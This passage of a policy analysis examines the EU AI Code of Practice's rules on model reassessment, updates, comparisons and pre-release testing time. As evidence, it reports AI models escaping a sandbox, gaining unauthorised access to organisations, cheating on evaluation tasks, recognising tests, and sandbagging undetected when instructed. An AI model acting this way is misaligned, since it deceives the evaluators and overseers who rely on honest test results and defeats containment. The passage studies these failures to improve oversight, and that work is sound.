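Critics can fairly object that the company with the most to gain from a release decides whether it is safe. The AI Office's powers are meant to discourage bad decisions, but they apply mainly after those decisions are made. Outside evaluators can find problems earlier, though the Code doesn't let them block a release either. The Commission encourages informal cooperation while a model is in training, which could give the Office a good picture of the risks before release, depending on how much the developer chooses to share.

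The design is defensible for models that a developer runs on its own servers. If the Office finds a serious flaw in the report, the developer can restrict access or switch the model off, which will often limit the harm to a few weeks of use. A few weeks is still too long for some risks, since a single successful biological attack could not be undone.

The case for the 15-day delay is much weaker when the developer publishes the weights. By the time the Office reads the evidence, the developer can no longer recall the copies. The good-faith condition doesn't solve this, because an honest developer can make a mistake. Nor does the Code expressly let the Office refuse the delay just because the weights are public. A better rule would require the full report at least two weeks before the weights are released, without giving the Office a veto. The developer would lose two weeks, but the Office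 could warn it while the weights were still private.

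## Model updates and repeat assessments

A developer decides whether a model's risks are acceptable based on how the model behaves at that point, the tests available and the uses it expects. All of these can change within weeks of release. Developers that sign the Code must therefore repeat the full assessment when their case for releasing the model weakens, and must review their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

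### When the case for release weakens

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code (Samwald and colleagues), a developer must update its Model Report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". It must base the update on a new full assessment. The Code gives these examples of grounds:

- A condition that the developer listed in its report as one that would defeat its argument has come true.
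- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when it answers.
- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one is involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- Better test methods appear, or something else suggests that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

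The need for a repeat assessment depends on whether the developer's safety argument still holds, not on how much the model has changed. If a model scored far below the developer's limit, it can change a lot before the argument fails, but a modest change may be enough if it only just passed. This rewards developers for leaving a wide safety margin, but also for making vague arguments, which are hard to undermine because they commit to little. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing.

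Incidents are a broad ground for reassessment because they include near misses at other companies. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, every signatory with a comparable model had reason to check whether its own argument still held. A developer that had assumed its test environments were secure might well have needed a new assessment.

#### How quickly the developer must act

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish any required assessment and report update before offering the changed version on the market. For the other grounds, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do this after becoming aware of them. The Code doesn't specify how long that is, but its guideline of 20 business days for testing suggests that one or two months would be reasonable for a single risk and a year would not. The model can stay on the market in the meantime only if its risks are still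 acceptable. Otherwise, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict or withdraw it as necessary, whether or not the new report is ready.

A developer planning a change must judge whether it is material before fully assessing it. Platforms face the same problem under the DSA's "critical impact" test. The Code at least provides a screening step, since developers already run lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points such as the addition of new tools.

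The AI Office may see the update only after the changed model is in use. The developer must give the Office access within five business days of approving the update, and the possible 15-business-day delay for a first Model Report also applies here. If the two periods can be added, the Office could wait four weeks.

### Reviews at fixed intervals

A developer must also give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is "amongst their respective most capable models available on the market". The comparison is with the developer's own models, so a company far behind the frontier must still update the report on its best one. The update again requires a full assessment. The developer does not have to provide it if:

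1. the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report,
2. the developer will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or
3. the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

The exception for unchanged models is a reasonable way to avoid paperwork, but a model can become more dangerous without changing, for example if criminals find better ways to use it. The developer then depends on its monitoring to notice that its argument has weakened. On 17 July 2026, the AI Office and signatories discussed how evidence from real-world use could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

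The developer must review its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework or the developer's adherence to it. The review covers whether the Framework suits the models the developer expects to develop over the next 12 months, and whether the developer has followed it. If the developer has broken the Framework's rules and might do so again, it must make a plan to fix this.

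The 12 months run from "their placing of the model on the market", which is unclear for a company with several models. If every release restarted the period, a company releasing a model every few months would never have to do a yearly review. The period should therefore run from the first model the Framework covers.

A yearly review may also leave out what the company has learned since release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind's process for handling new risks found after deployment at 10%. The company had promised to update its list of risk areas at least annually but had not described how a newly discovered risk would lead to new analysis.

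Each update to a Framework or Model Report needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks, shows why this is useful. One developer went from discussing possible improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every 12 months. Another passage, which defined a notably more capable model as one with at least four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), was removed, and the study found no explanation. Under the Code, the AI Office should receive such explanations, but the public may not. The Code requires developers to publish at most a summary, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the summary need not include the changelog.

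### Similarly safe or safer models

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is no riskier than one the developer can already treat as safe. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model might qualify on the risk of biological weapons but not on the risk of cyberattacks.

The developer first needs a safe reference model. Unless that model was released before the Code's publication in July 2025, it must have passed the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. The developer must also know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The developer can use another company's model if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters.

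The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from measurement error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect such an increase.

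A developer whose model qualifies does not have to involve outside evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for all its identified risks, the developer does not have to do the six-month update either. The developer also does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. It must still complete its own assessment before release.

In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos called the clause broad and said it is one reason the Code focuses so heavily on frontier models. This focus makes sense because outside evaluators learn little from testing a slightly weaker version of a model they have already examined.

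Benchmark scores are not enough for the comparison, however, because a model can behave worse without becoming more capable. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model broke constraints less often in five families and more often in four. Several differences were within sampling noise, and the study relies mainly on the increases in violations for Grok and GPT. Even so, a developer should test a new model's tendencies before concluding that it knows of no relevant difference.

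Comparisons are especially limited for models with downloadable weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports measuring how much risk a model adds to what is already available, but warns that a comparison at release cannot show how much harm will follow. It gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical if users bypassed its safeguards. Other people could weaken those safeguards further by fine-tuning the model.

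If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to fulfil all the duties it had skipped. Discovering that the reference model is dangerous would usually also undermine the developer's case for the similar model. The developer would then have to update the similar model's report within a reasonable time, well before the six months were up.

#### Can developers chain comparisons?

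A developer might compare model B with model A, then use B as the reference for model C, and so on. The Code does not explicitly forbid this, but it requires a reference model to have undergone the full assessment, and it refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment for similarly safe models. This suggests that a model whose developer skipped such parts cannot be a reference, though the developer could reply that it completed everything required for that model.

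Suppose the developer wins that argument. In the earlier example, it needed stronger safeguards against cyberattacks once a model solved more than 41% of a set of hacking tasks. Its first model solves 33%, and each new model gains 1.5 percentage points, which the developer dismisses as minor. The sixth new model scores 42%, above the 41% threshold, although no single comparison showed a material increase.

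The developer should still notice this, because it must check every model against its limits as well as against the reference. But outside evaluators need not have tested any of the six, and in the example they usually got 4 points more out of a model than the developer's staff did. Chaining would therefore remove the outside check while the risk gradually grew. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each model with one that had gone through the full assessment without exemptions.

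### Changes that are hard to classify

#### A changed system prompt

A system prompt is a set of instructions given to a model before a conversation begins. Changing it does not alter the model's weights. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, therefore treats better prompting as a change to the system around the model. The law has not settled the line between model and system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) found that it is unclear what counts as a model and how much change creates a new one.

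A developer could use this uncertainty to argue that a new system prompt is not a "deliberate change to a model" and that the developer can wait until after the change to reassess the risks. That argument is weak under the Code, which lists new tools and extra computing power among the changes that can require an update, although neither alters the weights. The developer must also include the system prompt in its Model Report.

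So the developer should ask whether its case for release depended on the old prompt. Adding an instruction to give shorter answers probably makes no difference. But if the developer relied on an instruction to refuse help with hacking as a safeguard, it would need to do a new assessment before removing that instruction. Since staff can edit a prompt in minutes, the developer should decide in advance which lines they may not change without a test.

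#### New access to the web

Giving a model a web browser does not always require a new assessment, even though Measure 7.6 mentions access to additional tools. The Code requires developers to test a model with the tools they plan to give it. If a developer tested the model with a browser before release, it can switch the browser on later without undermining its argument.

If the developer tested the model only without a browser, the result could be very different with one. For example, the model might have solved 35% of the hacking tasks without web access but solve 43% with it. The new score is over the 41% limit, so the developer needs stronger safeguards and a completed assessment before it gives customers the browser.

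The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, under which a change that the provider foresaw in its original assessment does not count as a "substantial modification". Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers will soon be able to predict the effects of fine-tuning well enough to approve it in advance. The effects of adding a browser are easier to predict, because the developer can connect one to the finished model and test the combination.

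#### A long series of small updates

Suppose a developer releases a slightly better version of the same model every week. The model starts at 35% on the hacking tasks and gains 0.4 points with each update. No single update looks material, but the Code requires a comparison with the justification in the current Model Report, not with last week's version. The developer stated that a gain of more than 5 points would defeat that justification. The 13th update brings the total gain to 5.2 points, so the developer must complete a new assessment before releasing it.

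A developer that compares only consecutive versions could miss this. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures drift as the share of requests for which the outcome, such as answering or refusing, differs between one version and the next:

D(t, t+1) = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x. If the measure is 1% every week, each check looks reassuring, but after 26 weeks the outcomes could differ from the original for up to 26% of requests. *RADE* also recommends testing every update on the same set of requests. A developer that keeps the original results can then measure the total change.

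Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a measure that adds up better. It takes the difference between the old and new scores for each capability, ignores whether it is a rise or a fall, and adds the differences together:

d(A, B) = |A₁ − B₁| + |A₂ − B₂| + … + |Aₙ − Bₙ|

If each capability keeps moving in the same direction, the weekly distances add up to the total distance from the original. If some capabilities rise and later fall, the sum overstates the total, which is safer than understating it. The developer should also track each dangerous capability separately, because a single sum counts an 8-point gain in hacking the same as eight 1-point gains in harmless skills.

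*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that small changes outside training, in how an AI agent stores data, can also accumulate until earlier privacy assurances no longer hold. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) takes a different approach and proposes testing the process that produces the updates. Because results from one saved version don't describe the next, developers would state in advance how often a fine-tuning recipe produces a model that fails its tests. For the recipes in the paper, a full audit took minutes to hours of computing, but repeating a frontier developer's training many times would take far more.

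The six-month rule is a useful backstop, but only if the model is still among the developer's most capable. The rule's exception for unchanged models does not contain the word "materially", so on a literal reading the update is still due even if the model's capabilities have grown only slightly.

#### A stronger model every four weeks

Suppose a developer releases a more capable model every four weeks, each from a new pre-training run. By the time the first model is six months old, the developer has released six more capable ones, so the first is unlikely to be among its most capable models. Even if it were, the developer could rely on the exception for a more capable model due in less than a month, because its next release is always less than a month away. The developer may therefore never have to make the six-month update for any of its models.

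The developer must still fully assess each new model before release, which makes 13 assessments a year. If the releases instead came from one pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as versions of the same model, and the developer would have to reassess it before each material change.

The weakness is that a developer has no fixed date for reassessing older models that customers still use, though it must keep monitoring them and reassess if its argument fails. Assessing a new model doesn't fill this gap, because the older model may have weaker safeguards. The Code's definition of a model already treats wide use as a reason to include a version in the risk assessment. The drafters could likewise extend the six-month rule to every widely used model with systemic risk.

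### When another company modifies the model

If a company other than the original developer modifies a model on its own behalf, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too. The company must then notify the Commission and assess the new model's systemic risks.

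If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the earlier example of a model trained with 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows the figure can use about 10^26 FLOP before it crosses the limit, roughly 31 times as much as a company that doesn't. The first company could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model, five times the threshold for a new model with systemic risk, and still stay below its limit.

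The Commission uses a relative limit because the same amount of extra training data requires more compute on a larger model. It also believes that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. Both reasons are sensible, but compute is a poor measure of danger here. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes techniques that increase a model's capabilities while saving training compute, and removing a model's safeguards may take very little compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently cross the limit, but it calls the criterion indicative, so it could still act against a small but dangerous modification.

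Below the limit, most of the responsibility stays with the original developer. Under the Code, the developer's safeguards must be sufficiently robust against attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, and a material change in how people use the model can require a new report. If customers fine-tune a model through the developer's API, the Commission may regard the developer as the modifier, because the developer controls the weights.

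*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses ways to make original developers do more, such as vetting customers before allowing fine-tuning or limiting how much compute customers may use. These measures could work for models behind an API. Once the weights are public, the developer has no practical way to enforce them, so lawmakers would have to regulate the companies that modify the models. Testing how much a model's behaviour changes, as Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest, would be more accurate than measuring compute, but they leave the choice of threshold to policymakers.

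### Would the DSA's test catch the same changes?

The table applies the DSA's "critical impact" test and the Code's "materially undermined" test to a designated platform that develops its own model with systemic risk and runs it as a chatbot.

| Change | DSA: critical impact likely? | Code: case materially undermined? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot can edit photos of real people | Probably yes | Yes, if the case did not allow for it |
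| Platform opens the chatbot to teenagers | Probably yes | Possibly, as a change in use |
| Platform pays users for watching videos | Probably yes | No, because the model is not involved |
| Hackers find a reliable way around the model's safeguards | No, because the platform launches nothing | Probably yes |
| Better tests reveal a dangerous ability | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| Many small updates add up to a large change | Perhaps not for any single update | Yes, once the total defeats the argument |

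The Code's test covers more kinds of events than the test for platforms because it doesn't depend on a launch. When a new danger appears in an existing product, a developer has to reopen its assessment within a reasonable time, while a platform can wait for its yearly one.

The DSA's test depends less on what the company chose to examine last time because, as the Commission reads it, the test also covers risks that the platform's last report missed. The Grok case shows why this could matter. The Code lists non-consensual intimate images among the examples that developers must draw on when they identify risks, but not among the four risks that every developer must assess. If a developer wrongly decided that such images posed no systemic risk, its report would contain no argument about them that a new photo-editing tool could undermine. The developer could still have to reopen its assessment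 because the tool materially changed what the model can do, but it might overlook the same risk again.

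## Is there enough time to assess a model before release?

The argument that a full assessment before release cannot keep pace with AI development has four premises:

1. A sound assessment takes weeks.
2. New models arrive too fast to allow those weeks.
3. The version that testers examine often differs from the version that customers get.
4. Important capabilities and failures appear only after release.

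If assessments take weeks that developers don't have, developers will rush their tests. The claims about versions and late discoveries would matter even if developers had plenty of time, because they could still test the wrong version or miss what only wide use reveals.

### Does a sound assessment take weeks?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares short and long testing periods for outside evaluators. With one to three weeks, evaluators can mostly use existing methods and materials, such as public benchmarks, shared prompts and basic red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour). These can reveal obvious weaknesses and show roughly whether a model is near a danger threshold. A short period also lets the developer keep its launch date and supervise the work with few staff. But evaluators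 usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat runs that failed.

With at least 20 business days, the Code's guideline for most tests, testers can do all of this and repeat their tests often enough to get statistically reliable scores. But the developer has to supervise them for longer and may have to delay the release. The model is also more likely to change during testing.

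This comparison is plausible, but it rests on published reports and expert discussions. Nobody seems to have had two teams test the same model, one for a week and the other for a month, to see what the first team missed. Charnock and colleagues also assume that staff numbers stay the same, so a longer period in their comparison means more hours of expert work. A developer could get some of those hours sooner by paying for a bigger team, but not all of them, because evaluators often have to see how a test fails before they can repair it.

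The time needed also depends on the model. Charnock and colleagues think that basic access might be enough for a minor update, while a leap in capabilities calls for much deeper access. A week might also be enough time to assess a minor update.

Outside evaluators have often had much less than 20 business days. In 2025, those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. The number of days is harder to establish for 2026, but the evaluators' conclusions show that some did not have enough time. In June, Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on the model's tests published at release, quotes findings from the evaluation group METR, which ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, aiming for a quick upper limit on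 the model's abilities.

It did not find one. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but called its evaluation preliminary. It wrote that a more confident assessment "would require more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer". So the premise holds for a model like this one, although METR needed harder tasks as well as more time.

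### Do new models arrive too fast?

The table shows how quickly Anthropic and OpenAI released their main models between April and September 2026.

| Date | Release | Days since the company's previous one in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, by invitation only | |
| 16 April | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 |
| 28 May | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| 9 June | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 |
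| 26 June | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol (date of METR's report) | |
| 1 September | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 84 |
| 3 September | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 69 |

The spring dates come from systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*, and the September dates come from two 2026 Axios articles, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* and *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

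Two of Anthropic's four intervals are shorter than 20 business days, or 28 calendar days. Even during the longest interval, Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 over the summer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company has since replaced Fable 5.1 with a stronger model, so the public has had three generations of Fable within six months.

But the interval between two releases is not the time available for testing, because a company can test several models at once. Counting Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, Anthropic released six models in the 147 days after Mythos Preview. If it had tested each of them for 28 days, the average number of assessments under way at any time would have been

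6 × 28 / 147 ≈ 1.1

Anthropic can presumably afford that. It would have needed two teams for 16 days in May, when the periods for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 would have overlapped.

The same schedule is harder on outside evaluators, because several developers rely on the same few groups. METR contributed to Anthropic's system card of 9 June and published its own report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. If METR had been given 28 days for each model, ending on those dates, it would have had to test both at once for 11 days. It doesn't accept payment from developers for this work, so more frequent releases don't bring it money to hire more staff.

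METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two evaluation reports made in partnership with developers so far in 2026, down from six in 2025. This suggests that even one of the best-known evaluators can't write a full report on every important release. The drop doesn't necessarily mean METR is testing less, since the list leaves out its work for Anthropic's system cards and METR has also spent time on broader reviews of companies' risks.

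### Do testers examine the version that customers get?

Outside testers often don't have enough time to assess a model before release. For Mythos 5, METR had a pre-release snapshot (a copy of the model saved before it was final), and the British government's AI Security Institute had early checkpoints (copies saved during training). Anthropic ran most of its own tests on the final version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, says that outside evaluators test "different iterations of the model", some with safety training and some without.

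OpenAI has shown that a developer can do better. METR (2026) reports that, to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the final version, a second version without guardrails, and the model's unfiltered reasoning. However, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report, and METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A high score from an early checkpoint is better evidence about the final model than a low one, as with quick tests during training. The British institute found that an early version of Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and the final version can very likely do the same. The early version failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but this is weaker evidence about the final version, which could have gained the ability in the remaining training.

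Some differences between versions are deliberate and useful. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block requests on subjects such as hacking. Testing Mythos 5 shows what a criminal could do after getting past those safeguards. Testers also need Fable 5 to learn how hard the safeguards are to get past.

Charnock and colleagues point out that longer testing can make the mismatch worse, because a developer may change the model a lot in the 20 business days before release. A developer can reduce the mismatch by having testers repeat part of their work on the final version. Suppose a snapshot solves 20 of 38 tasks. The earlier findings probably still apply if the final version solves 21, but the testers need more time if it solves 30.

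The product can also change after release while the model's weights stay the same. Within two days of launching Fable 5, Anthropic had started sending requests about building frontier AI models to an Opus model instead. Twenty-six days after release, OpenAI added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. No assessment can examine a product that the company has not yet designed, so the Code has separate rules for updates.

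### What comes to light after release?

#### Reassurance that arrived late

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks when METR (2026) published its review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by the model. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but it would have been less confident without those weeks of use free of major incidents. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught.

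METR was more critical of a second Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Its May review found that the report's evidence did not support this conclusion (METR, 2026). The report cited a survey on how people used the model, but the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests and the lack of any public report of such automation had since provided better evidence.

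So Anthropic was probably right about automation, but it hadn't shown this in its report. This is a serious problem when a rule requires the developer to justify its decision before release. If the model had been dangerous, the same weeks of public use might have revealed the danger through an accident.

#### A risk rating that went up

In June, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models as very low. By 1 September it had raised the rating to low, citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, including those about the Claude model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

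This is the most important revision of the year, but it doesn't fit the premise well. The failures happened during testing, not customer use, so a closer look at the test records might have revealed them without a release.

#### Mistakes in the tests

One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In mid-2026 the company found that the scores depended partly on which processor each run used. When it repeated the test using the same processor for every run, the measured speed-up rose from about 35 times to 51 times for Opus 4.7 and from 42 to 61 for Mythos Preview. OpenAI made a smaller correction 19 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, revising the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test incorrectly.

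These mistakes are a good reason to keep checking published results, but weak evidence that dangerous abilities emerge after release. In Anthropic's test, even the old scores were far above the lowest threshold, which was a fourfold speed-up.

The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 isn't strong evidence either. A government can have many reasons to stop a product, and the order alone doesn't show that Anthropic's assessment missed anything. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 22 days after its launch, according to Anthropic's *Newsroom*.

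#### Failures too rare for a test

Rare failures give the premise better support. If a model fails in a certain way with probability p on each task, the chance that n independent test tasks all miss the failure is

(1 − p)^n

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. A test of 54,000 tasks has a 5% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 18,000 tasks, and a 95% chance of missing one that happens once in a million. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, the rarer failure will happen about once a day.

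This calculation favours the test because it assumes that customers' tasks resemble the test tasks and that the company's monitoring catches every failure. Whether rare failures matter depends on what they are, since one wrong command in a million may be tolerable in a spreadsheet but not in a hospital's network.

Still, tests before release catch unusual behaviour. When an outside partner tested Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and disclosed it when it released the model.

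### How good are the replies?

#### Testing can run alongside training

A developer can start assessing a model before it is finished, and can collect evidence from internal use for weeks without delaying the release. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and it restricts access for an initial period before letting more staff use them as coding agents. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to automating AI research mainly because its staff had used the model extensively in their daily work.

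This reply shows that an assessment can take weeks of work without delaying release by weeks. It doesn't fix the mismatch between the tested and released versions, though, because a developer that tests earlier gets more of its evidence from unfinished models. Evidence from a company's own staff is also hard for outsiders to check, and the survey on Opus 4.6 shows that it can be weak.

#### Earlier results can be reused

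METR did this in November 2025 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR had already found that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain serious risks, so it mainly had to show that the new model was only a small improvement, with no critical change in its design, training incentives or permissions.

Reuse also makes Anthropic's shortest interval, the nine days between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, less worrying than it looks. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could rely on its conclusion about the earlier model for the risk of automated AI research. It did the same for Opus 4.8, but could not for Mythos 5, because that model was more capable than any before it.

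The Anthropic models in the table that advanced the company's own frontier were released on 7 April, 9 June and 1 September. The intervals are 63 and 84 days, both more than twice the 28 calendar days that a test period of 20 business days takes. Counting every release therefore overstates how often a developer has to start again. Reuse helps least when a model is much more capable than its predecessors, but such models are released less often.

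A developer still has to check each new model's behaviour and safeguards afresh.

#### Tests can be automated

Automation has made large tests practical. OpenAI uses AI attackers to look for ways around GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, and Anthropic automatically audits its models' behavior. Such tests can run overnight on each new version, which makes it easier to check whether findings from an earlier version still apply.

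Automation speeds up running tests much more than inventing them, so it would not have solved METR's problem with Mythos 5, a shortage of hard enough tasks. An automated test can also repeat the same error in every run. Anthropic's processor error, for example, affected all past runs.

#### A developer chooses its own release date

Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 twelve days after Opus 4.8. It had shown in April that it could delay a wider release, when it initially limited Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations because it considered its safeguards insufficient. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the public version followed less than three months later, with new protections against misuse.

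OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group first, but planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days". A broken safeguard may show up in that time, but a few days is too short to learn much about how people will use the model.

Developers hurry because rivals gain customers if one company waits a month. Competition does not excuse them, though, since the Code requires a developer to hold back a model when it can't justify the risks. The main weakness is in the companies' own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the 12 companies it studied used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as important as a pause in development. It was also unclear who could veto a decision. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking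 its own policy.

#### Which premises survive

The claim that models arrive too fast to assess is the weakest of the four. A large developer can test several models at once, reuse results for less capable ones and delay a launch if necessary. But models do arrive too fast for outside evaluators, who are few and can't set release dates.

A thorough assessment of a frontier model seems to take weeks, though much of the work can happen before the model is finished. The mismatch between the version tested and the version released also persists, mostly because of how developers treat outside testers. Developers could fix much of it by giving those testers the final version for the last part of their work.

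None of the replies removes the problem of late discoveries. Developers can reduce it by testing more and releasing in stages, but rare failures and new uses will still surprise them. This is a good reason to keep assessing models after release, but it doesn't justify skipping the assessment beforehand, just as rare side effects don't justify skipping tests of medicines.

### Would more days help?

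*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes problems on which experts lack scientific consensus from those where companies fail to carry out what experts already agree on. More time can fix many problems of the second kind. For example, a tester who gets one week and can't repeat a failed run would benefit from a second week. But another week of testing won't help if no existing test can answer the question.

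#### Tests that models have outgrown

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR noted in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people 8 hours or less, and that it needed much longer ones.

Four months later, METR could not get a robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by finding hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's result depended on how it treated those attempts:

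| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | |

Even the lowest estimate is longer than most of the original tasks. METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress.

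More days would have helped with the cheating, because METR could have repaired the tasks and run them again. They would have helped less with the shortage of long tasks, because someone has to do a task to find out how long it takes a person. A 270-hour task would take one person about 34 working days at 8 hours a day, and the whole 20-day period contains only 160 working hours. Evaluators have to build such tasks before a developer asks for a test, so they need steady funding between releases more than a longer period before each one.

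Developers have the same problem. Mythos 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so the company stopped using them as evidence that the model was safe. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests for malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other content because recent models had nearly perfect scores.

A test that models have outgrown is most troublesome when its result looks bad. In a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, a version without safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second, more serious level of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and its targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but manipulation is one of the four risks the Code names. A company that discounts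 a bad result for these reasons should not be able to rely on a good result from the same test. Until Anthropic has a better test, the cautious course is to assume that the model has reached the second level.

#### Tests that models recognise

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Anthropic found more signs of test awareness in Mythos 5 than in earlier models, and some did not appear in the model's written reasoning. To check its results, the company used real company code in some tests and suppressed the model's internal signs of awareness in others. It concluded that the problem was unlikely to have changed its overall findings but would become more important in future.

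If a model recognises a test every time, running the test for twice as long doesn't help, but giving evaluators better access to the model might. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators who can examine and alter a model's internal workings can find dangerous abilities that they would miss by only asking it questions. Such access creates security risks for the developer, who can reduce them by letting evaluators work on the developer's premises.

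Models may also deliberately do badly on tests. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do this without being caught, the model could escape detection. A low score on a test of a dangerous ability is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. The result doesn't show that the model would underperform without being told to, and OpenAI found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

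METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less of this behaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide it. METR believes that evaluators cannot tell whether this has happened from traditional tests before release, because they need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A developer that wants to find out should therefore open its monitoring records and training history to outside evaluators, even if that means giving them fewer days with the model itself.

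## Other schedules: continuous assessment, periodic reports and slower releases

Outside evaluators run out of time largely because their work starts when a model is nearly finished and ends when the developer releases it. In September 2026, METR (2026) had 10 business days of API access to Claude Opus 5.5, half the Code's guideline. Anthropic and OpenAI tried other schedules during 2026. Between them, they let evaluators work inside the company, reported on several models' risks at once, reviewed models before each wider use, and delayed training and releases.

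### Evaluators inside the company

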